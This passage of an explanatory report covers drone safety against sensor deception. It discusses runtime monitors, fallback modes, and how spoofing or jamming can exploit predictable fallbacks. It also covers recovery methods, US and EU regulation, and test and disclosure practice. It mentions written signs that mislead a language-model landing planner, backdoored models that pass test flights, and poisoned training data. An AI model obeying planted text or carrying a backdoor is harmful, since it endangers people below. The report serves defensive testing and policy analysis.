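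The lighter drones follow from about 2 metres, so a 3-metre limit would make the feature useless. With a 1-metre limit and 0.3 metres allowed for sensor error, the same formula gives a maximum approach speed of about 1.5 metres a second at 2 metres. The drone would then close gaps slowly, which its owner might not like.

Real flight is more complex than movement along a line, so a more advanced monitor calculates every position the drone could reach in the next few seconds, allowing for wind and possible commands. It switches if any of those positions is unsafe. It has to finish the calculation before the result is out of date.

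The weak point is the measurement of D. Most research on runtime safety assumes that nobody is manipulating the sensors, according to *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025). If an attacker makes the measured value too small, the drone stops unnecessarily, and if they make it too large, the backup takes over too late. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) proposes a framework for guaranteeing safety under severe sensor spoofing, but any such method needs some trustworthy information.

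A simple rule can also cause a crash, as when Amazon's MK30s switched off their motors in mid-air. Any command that stops the motors should require agreement between independent sensors.

Runtime assurance works best for hazards that a sensor can measure directly, such as a nearby wall. A rule that keeps the drone inside a boundary on a map fails if the drone's estimate of its position is wrong. It is also hard to write a simple test for whether a roof is free of people, because recognising people usually takes another learned model.

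### Where the drone goes after an alarm

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the goal of a fallback as a "minimal risk condition", such as a car stopped on the hard shoulder. A drone has no real equivalent in the air, because hovering uses up the battery and the drone eventually has to come down.

| Fallback | What it requires | Main danger to people | How an attacker could exploit it |
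|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Working motion sensors and a reliable position or camera view | The drone stays overhead as its battery drains | Keep it hovering until it has to land |
| Return | A reliable position and enough battery | It flies over more people on the way | Falsify its position so that it returns to the wrong place |
| Land | A reliable height and a clear space | Its propellers come down among people | Bring it within reach of a thief |
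| Parachute | Enough height to open | Nobody can steer it away from a crowd | Cause a false alarm that ends the flight |

If a drone is over a crowd and its motion sensors still work, the best first response is usually a short hover, which gives it time to find a clear direction. It should then move away from the crowd before landing. If only the camera is suspect, returning by satellite navigation makes sense. If the satellite position is suspect, the drone could hover using its cameras and then land nearby.

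When sound or radio interference corrupts the motion sensors, the drone may be unable to hover, return or land under control, and a parachute may be the only option. A 36-kilogram drone slowed by a parachute to 5 metres a second would hit the ground with 450 joules, about a third of the energy of a fall from the MK30's delivery height. At that speed, a descent from 60 metres would take 12 seconds, and a wind of 5 metres a second would carry the drone 60 metres sideways. Near the ground, where a delivery drone is closest to its customer, a parachute might not open in time.

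Attackers can exploit a drone's fallbacks because these are predictable. In *Tractor Beam* (2019), Noh, Kwon and colleagues studied how four consumer drones responded to GPS problems and used those responses to push the drones in chosen directions. They confirmed the method through field experiments and software simulations. The models, which include two versions of the DJI Phantom, are old, but the problem applies to any drone whose emergency behaviour an attacker can test in advance.

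Sharifi and colleagues explain that losing the control link can make a drone hover, return or make a forced landing, depending on the autopilot's settings. Someone who jams that link may therefore be able to choose when this response starts.

Adding fallbacks also adds software to choose between them. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* warns that this software adds its own failure modes, which safety researchers tend to neglect. A drone with four fallbacks and six possible sensor faults has 24 combinations of fault and fallback to consider, even if only one fault occurs at a time.

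### Recovery after a false reading

Instead of ending the flight, a drone can discard the false reading and continue. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents DeLorean, which examines errors in the vehicle's estimated motion to work out which sensors are under attack. It then disconnects those sensors from the controller and uses the others. In tests of DeLorean on four real and two simulated vehicles, the vehicles completed their missions in 93% of cases. That figure covers several kinds of robotic vehicle, so it isn't a success rate for delivery drones.

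*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false GPS signal that makes a drone overestimate its height and start to descend. The drone's software notices that the GPS readings don't match the expected effect of its commands. It replaces the readings with a "virtual sensor", a height predicted from those commands and a physical model of the drone. A recovery controller then returns the drone to a safe height. The results were slightly better when the software could identify the false sensor and keep using the rest.

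A virtual sensor becomes less accurate with time. If the model misjudges the drone's acceleration by a constant amount b, for instance because of wind, the position error after t seconds is roughly:

error = ½ × b × t²

If b is 0.1 metres per second squared, the error is about 1 metre after 5 seconds, 5 metres after 10 seconds and 45 metres after 30 seconds. The drone may have enough time to climb or stop, but not to finish a delivery.

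Long attacks and attacks on several sensors are harder to recover from. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), methods that relied on Kalman filter predictions did worse in these cases. The paper's new method did substantially better, but only in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole.

Groups of drones have another option, because a drone with a reliable position can help its neighbours correct theirs. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* reports a software simulation of eight drones in which recovery kept the position error to 0.39 metres, compared with a GPS drift of 10.1 metres. If the group can measure the distances between its members, only some of them need an independent reference, but a parcel drone flying alone cannot be corrected this way.

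Existing recovery methods also need a list of safe landing places before takeoff, and they fail if a listed place is unsafe when the drone needs it. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose having a language model choose a landing place from the camera view and a separate program verify that the place is safe and reachable. They had not yet evaluated the complete design. The verification program is essential because CHAI showed that a written sign can mislead this kind of choice.

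### How quickly a pilot can help

If a pilot takes ten seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and respond, a drone approaching at 5.6 metres a second travels 56 metres in that time, and an MK30 at top cruising speed travels 330 metres. Ten seconds is an assumption, because published measurements of delivery pilots' response times are hard to find, but even two seconds would be too long for a drone following from a few metres away.

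The wait could be much longer if an attack affects many drones at once. Suppose jamming causes alarms on 24 drones, and one pilot spends 30 seconds on each. The last drone waits eleven and a half minutes, longer than the ten-minute flights in the earlier example. The onboard fallback has to keep each drone safe without the control link until the pilot reaches it. The pilot can then decide where to send a hovering drone or whether to stop further departures.

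Frequent false alarms would make pilots slower too. A pilot who has dismissed a hundred alarms without finding an attack will probably take less care over the next one. The alarm should therefore show which sensors disagree and include the camera image, so the pilot has more than a warning light to judge by.

### Weight, power and delay

DroneXL (2026) notes that neither cross-checking sensors nor detecting implausible tracking is trivial in lightweight consumer drones. A 10-gram sensor adds 4% to the weight of a 250-gram aircraft. On a larger drone, power can be a tighter limit than weight. If the motors use 150 watts to hover and an extra computer uses 15, flight time falls by about 9%, before counting the computer's weight.

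Delay also reduces safety because the drone travels further before it stops. At 5.6 metres a second, each extra tenth of a second before braking adds 56 centimetres. A larger, slower model could detect slightly more attacks but leave the drone less room to stop. For this reason, Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues want to keep their recovery model below 0.2 billion parameters, although a model that small may judge unfamiliar scenes less well.

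A rangefinder and a stopping rule need only a few calculations per reading. For a small drone that follows people, they are probably a better use of limited weight and power than another learned monitor.

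## Security tests and legal rules for drones near people

US aviation regulators mainly check that a drone is reliable and that outsiders can't break into its systems. They don't require manufacturers to fit an independent rangefinder to a drone that follows people, or to test what happens when someone tries to deceive its camera. A pending rule would apply much the same approach to far more flights.

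### What a US company has to show today

Most commercial drones in the US fly under Part 107, which requires a pilot or a team of observers to keep the aircraft in sight. To fly it out of sight, an operator needs a waiver for its particular flights, as Badgi explains, so the evidence varies from one waiver to the next.

A manufacturer can also have a design certified. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2023) set out proposed requirements for Asylon's DroneSentry, a 19-pound (8.7-kilogram) security drone designed to patrol beyond the pilot's sight and over people, with up to five aircraft per pilot. Asylon would have to do the following:

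- test all software that could affect safety, and track every change to it
- fly the drone in the worst permitted combinations of weight, wind, temperature and other conditions, without a crash, a loss of control or an emergency landing outside the recovery area
- make the GPS, the control link and other equipment fail at the most critical point of a flight, and show that the drone stays under control and inside its permitted area
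- identify and reduce the risks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions"

These are demanding tests of reliability, but they don't require attempts to deceive the drone. The criteria list GPS failure among the probable failures but don't mention a steady false position. Asylon would have to test obstacle detection only if it wanted approval for that feature. A collision counts as a failure, so a drone wouldn't pass if an umbrella drew it into the person holding the umbrella during a test flight, but the criteria don't require a test of this attack. A drone running a model with a backdoor could also pass every test flight.

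### What Part 108 would add

The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 to allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline. The Transportation Department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, has said the final text will be very close to the public version, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026). When the FAA reopened comments in January, it asked about right of way and how aircraft detect each other, so the cybersecurity provisions may well survive unchanged.

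The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms), about 16 times as much as Amazon's MK30, without a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead test their designs against standards agreed by industry. They would declare that the designs comply and accept full liability for that declaration, according to Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*. Liability gives them a reason to test carefully, but if the standard doesn't mention hostile patterns, a manufacturer can truthfully declare compliance without testing its drones against them.

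*Hacker No Fly Zone* (Ferraro, 2025) describes the cybersecurity provisions, which would require operators to have a written policy, reviewed every year, for keeping intruders out of their systems, limiting what each employee can access and responding to attacks. The companies that manage drone traffic would have similar duties. Manufacturers would have to protect their aircraft from the same "electronic interactions" as in Asylon's criteria. The FAA expects to accept a standard similar to the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. These measures would help protect update servers and ground stations, making it harder to install an altered model, but they wouldn't require manufacturers to test how their object trackers respond to printed patterns.

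Part 108 would ban flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and crowded parks, where a crash would hurt the most people. This ban may do more to protect people from a deliberate crash than the cybersecurity sections, though a drone given a false position could still fly over a gathering.

Another provision could help an attacker. It would require drones to yield to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position over ADS-B, so an operator whose software ignored a suspected fake signal would risk breaking the rule.

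### Which attacks the definition covers

The protection that Part 108 would require depends largely on the meaning of "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposal for crewed aircraft, uses a definition from the aviation standards body RTCA. It covers human actions that could affect an aircraft through unauthorised access to, or disruption or modification of, its information or system interfaces. This includes malware and "the effects of external systems", but not physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. Ferraro describes the term in Part 108 in the same way. The FAA's fact sheet uses looser wording, saying that manufacturers would have to protect drones from "intentional electronic interference", which could easily be taken to include jamming.

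Applied to the attacks on drones, the definition gives roughly these results:

| Attack | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model installed through a hacked update server | Yes | Someone changed the software without permission |
| Poisoned public training data | Unclear | Nobody broke into the manufacturer's systems |
| False satellite signals | Probably | They supply false information through the drone's receiver |
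| Jamming | No | The definition excludes it |
| Sound aimed at a gyroscope | Probably not | It acts physically on the sensor |
| Bright lights and printed patterns | Probably not | The camera works normally, and nobody gains access to it |
| Written signs | Unclear | The words act as a command but arrive as part of an ordinary picture |

The 2024 proposal supports the answer on satellite signals, because the FAA (2024) lists GPS data among the possible sources of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether the phrase "external systems" covers other deceptive inputs. A lamp aimed at a drone is arguably an external system, though a manufacturer's lawyer would probably call it a physical attack. The FAA could settle this by naming deceptive sensor inputs in its guidance. The same ambiguity could arise in Australia, where the regulator, CASA, bases its cybersecurity advice for drone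 makers on the same concept.

### What operators would have to report

Under Part 108, an operator would have to report a cybersecurity incident within 96 hours if it caused a loss of control or gave someone unauthorised access. Ferraro points out that the 96 hours run from the incident, not from its discovery. If someone altered a model on 1 March and the company found out on 1 June, the deadline would have passed on 5 March. A deadline that ran from discovery would be much better suited to backdoor attacks.

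Attacks that don't count as cybersecurity incidents may still show up in other reports. Operators would have to report unplanned landings, losses of control and property damage above $500, whatever the cause. The FAA could look for clusters in these reports, such as several unexplained landings beside one building. But the flight records listed in the fact sheet cover times, routes and staff, not the camera images and raw sensor readings that would reveal a deception.

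The US Chamber of Commerce wants to limit the reporting duty to cyber incidents that affect the safety of drone operations (Beard, 2025, *U.S. Chamber calls on FAA to harmonize cyber reporting requirements*). Operators would then not have to report a stolen payroll file. But the change could also delay warnings of break-ins to servers that hold training data, since such a break-in may not affect a flight for months.

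### Limits on who makes the hardware

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves radio equipment for sale in the US. Since 13 October 2026 it has refused to authorise "logic-bearing hardware" from companies on its Covered List, a register of equipment and suppliers it considers a national security risk. It also refuses devices that contain such hardware if it would refuse the same device from the listed company itself. Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026) gives the definition of such hardware as a physical component that uses digital techniques and timing signals of more than 9,000 pulses a second. This covers almost any modern chip but not housings, fasteners, wiring or plain battery cells.

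The rule reduces the risk that a listed supplier hides something malicious in a chip or in the software delivered with it. It does much less to prevent the attacks researchers have demonstrated. Model weights and training data aren't physical components, so a US manufacturer could buy every chip from an approved supplier and still download a poisoned model. A drone that estimates distance from the size of a tracking box has the same weakness wherever its processor was made. A replacement gyroscope may also resonate, though perhaps at a different frequency.

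The FCC is also considering whether to stop imports and sales of some foreign drones that it has already authorised. Harrison (2026), in *FCC proposes revocation of certain UAS authorizations*, stresses that this is only a proposal. It covers what the FCC calls military-grade drones, a group that includes models with lidar. If the FCC adopts it, some operators could lose access to a sensor that measures distance independently, unless other suppliers provide it.

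### Who may interfere with a drone

US law bans wilful interference with authorised radio communications. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) ruled that this ban doesn't apply when the federal government tests or uses counter-drone technology, including jammers. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the 2026 defence authorisation act, extended counter-drone powers to state and local authorities. Previously only a few federal agencies could jam, intercept or disable a drone. The Act requires training and approved equipment. An interim rule implementing it followed in July 2026. Badgi considers it an open question whether local authorities can use these powers effectively.

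Private companies didn't gain the same powers. In May 2026, the FAA proposed letting owners of critical infrastructure apply for flight restrictions over their sites. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Releases Section 2209 NPRM*, such a restriction wouldn't authorise jamming or capturing a drone. A site manager can report an unknown drone over a crane but can't lawfully jam it.

An umbrella doesn't transmit anything, so the radio ban doesn't apply to it. But deliberately damaging an aircraft is a federal crime, and the FAA treats drones as aircraft. Someone who uses a printed pattern to bring down a stalker's drone could therefore face charges, though a court might accept self-defence as an excuse.

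Lawful jamming also endangers drones that are not its target. If police jam a drone near a stadium, a parcel drone passing nearby may lose its signals too. Delivery companies therefore have to prepare for jamming, even though manufacturers' cybersecurity duties under Part 108 do not cover it.

### European rules

Europe regulates drones according to the risk of the flight. For the lightest consumer classes, product rules require a drone in follow-me mode to stay within 50 metres of its pilot. This limit doesn't stop the drone from coming too close.

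Deliveries and patrols beyond the pilot's sight usually need an authorisation based on SORA, the specific operations risk assessment. The operator rates the danger to people below from the drone's size and speed and the population density. It also rates the chance of meeting other aircraft, and the two ratings together give one of six levels. Higher levels require stronger evidence that the operator has met a list of safety objectives. A cyber extension extends those objectives to cover protection against deliberate interference. The structure is sensible, but like the usual ground-risk estimate, the population rating doesn't rise when an attacker has a reason to strike while the area is crowded.

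EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, comes closer to addressing attacks that deceive machine-learning components. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, it asks applicants to identify security threats specific to trained models, such as poisoned data and inputs designed to mislead them, and to show that the countermeasures work. The guidance covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and leaves more advanced automation for later. A drone that flies itself while one pilot supervises many may not fit clearly into either group. EASA began consulting on formal specifications in late 2025.

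The EU's AI Act largely leaves drones to aviation law. Its requirements for high-risk systems, which include robustness against attempts to manipulate a model, don't apply directly to a drone's safety components. The European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so their effect on drones depends on what EASA and the Commission do.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, may affect consumer drones sooner. It exempts products certified under EU aviation law, but most small drones have no such certificate. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main security requirements apply from December 2027. The Act defines "vulnerability" broadly, so a tracker that can be misled by a printed pattern might count as having one, though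 a manufacturer could dispute this.

### A credible test programme

A company that wants to show its security drone can follow people safely, even when someone tries to deceive it, should begin by describing the attacker. For example, the attacker might stand 10 to 40 metres away, carry one printed object, own the same model of drone, know how its defences work and have five attempts. Without such a description, nobody can check a claim that the drone is "resistant to adversarial attack".

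The company then has to define failure by what the drone does, such as coming within 3 metres of a person or landing outside its recovery area. A misplaced tracking box doesn't count as a failure if a rangefinder stops the drone in time. The testers should also count unnecessary stops during ordinary flights, because otherwise a drone that never moved would get a perfect score.

Testing can start in simulation, where testers can run thousands of attacks cheaply without hurting anyone. They then try the worst attacks on recorded video and in bench tests with real sensors, and repeat those that still work in free flight over an empty site, with dummies in place of people. A text benchmark such as α³-SecBench can screen a language-model planner at the start, but can't replace the flight tests. At each stage, testers also need harmless controls, such as a plain umbrella or a gust of wind, to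 separate the effect of the attack from ordinary errors.

The number of flights matters more than companies may expect. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as p, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 / n

| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in five attempts at that rate |
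|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

Ten flights without a failure are therefore very weak evidence of safety. Even 300 support the 1% figure only for attacks and conditions like those in the test. If all 300 took place in one car park on one cloudy afternoon, they provide little evidence about low sun or a longer lens.

An average success rate can hide an attack that usually works. Suppose testers fly ten patterns 30 times each. Nine never work, and the tenth works 24 times. The average success rate is 8%, but an attacker who has tested the same drone will use the tenth pattern, which works 80% of the time. The company should report the result for the most effective pattern and then let the testers improve that pattern. Testers discovered PercepGuard's near-total failure against adapted patterns only because they knew how PercepGuard worked.

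Each model update can invalidate earlier test results. If a test flight takes five minutes, 300 flights take 25 hours. At Zipline's pace of roughly nine updates a year, repeating them after every update would take about 225 hours a year for one type of attack. A large delivery company could afford this, but a small maker of security drones probably couldn't. A cheaper plan is to replay every recorded attack after each update, fly the 30 hardest cases, and repeat the full set when the model, the sensors or the control software changes substantially. Testers would have to keep adding new attacks, since developers may otherwise tune the model to the old ones.

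Independent test sites would spread the cost of testing. In its comments on Part 108, Notre Dame's Drone Response Lab asked the FAA to certify such sites and accept their results as baseline evidence of compliance. The sites would also provide a check on manufacturers, who would otherwise declare compliance based on their own tests.

The ban on interference makes radio attacks harder to test outdoors. In a companion ruling, the FCC (2026) notes that federal contractors may benefit from the government's exemption. A company without a government contract may need to work with an organization that has permission.

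### Reporting a weakness before publishing it

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a weakness privately to the manufacturer, allows time for a response (often 90 days) and then publishes. The umbrella and DoubleStar teams both reported their findings to DJI, which announced no fix.

The usual practice for disclosing vulnerabilities assumes that the manufacturer can send out a software patch before the details become public. This often fails for attacks on sensors and trained models, because the fix may require a new sensor or months of retraining. Operators can act sooner if they are told about the attack. A police force, for example, could stop using automatic following near crowds while it waits for a fix. To do this, it needs to know the conditions and consequences of the attack, but not the pattern used to carry it out. Researchers can publish their success rates, controls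 and the limits of the attack, and share the working pattern only with the manufacturer and trusted testers.

The proposed Part 108 could make it harder for manufacturers to ignore a researcher's private report. They would have 10 calendar days to notify the FAA of an "identified hazard" in an accepted drone. The proposal doesn't define "hazard", though Ferraro thinks the FAA could reasonably include cybersecurity incidents. If the term also covered a demonstrated deception, a researcher's report with flight results could start the 10-day period. Manufacturers might then avoid looking for weaknesses themselves, so the FAA would need to treat a manufacturer's early report as good conduct rather than an admission of negligence.

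### Should the rules specify the design or the result?

A prescriptive rule specifies equipment or a method, for example that every drone that follows people must carry a rangefinder. An inspector can check this in minutes, and a careful manufacturer doesn't lose sales to a cheaper rival that leaves the sensor out. But such rules become outdated. Attackers may learn to mislead the rangefinder, and a better solution might not satisfy the rule. Meachum told a drone industry event that the Transportation Department didn't want to be "tied in knots" in a few years by a rule that excluded new technology.

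A performance-based rule specifies the result, for example that the drone must not come within 3 metres of a person. Badgi favours this approach because operators could meet a safety standard with onboard sensors, ground equipment or something not yet invented. It also suits attacks that change faster than regulations. But Ferraro warns that flexible requirements leave "risky room for interpretation". The risk is greatest where nobody measures the result. For example, a company could use good passwords and signed updates to meet a broad requirement to protect the aircraft from interference, even if its drone still flew into an umbrella.

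The better option is to prescribe the test and let manufacturers decide how to pass it. The FAA could specify the attacker's capabilities, what counts as failure, the minimum number of flights and the changes that require a retest. It would have to update the list of attacks regularly, which is easier to do in a technical standard than in a federal regulation. The number of flights could rise with the drone's weight and the density of people below, since a 250-gram drone shouldn't need the same tests as a 600-kilogram one. Fixed design rules still make sense for a few well-understood hazards, such as motors that switch off in mid-air.
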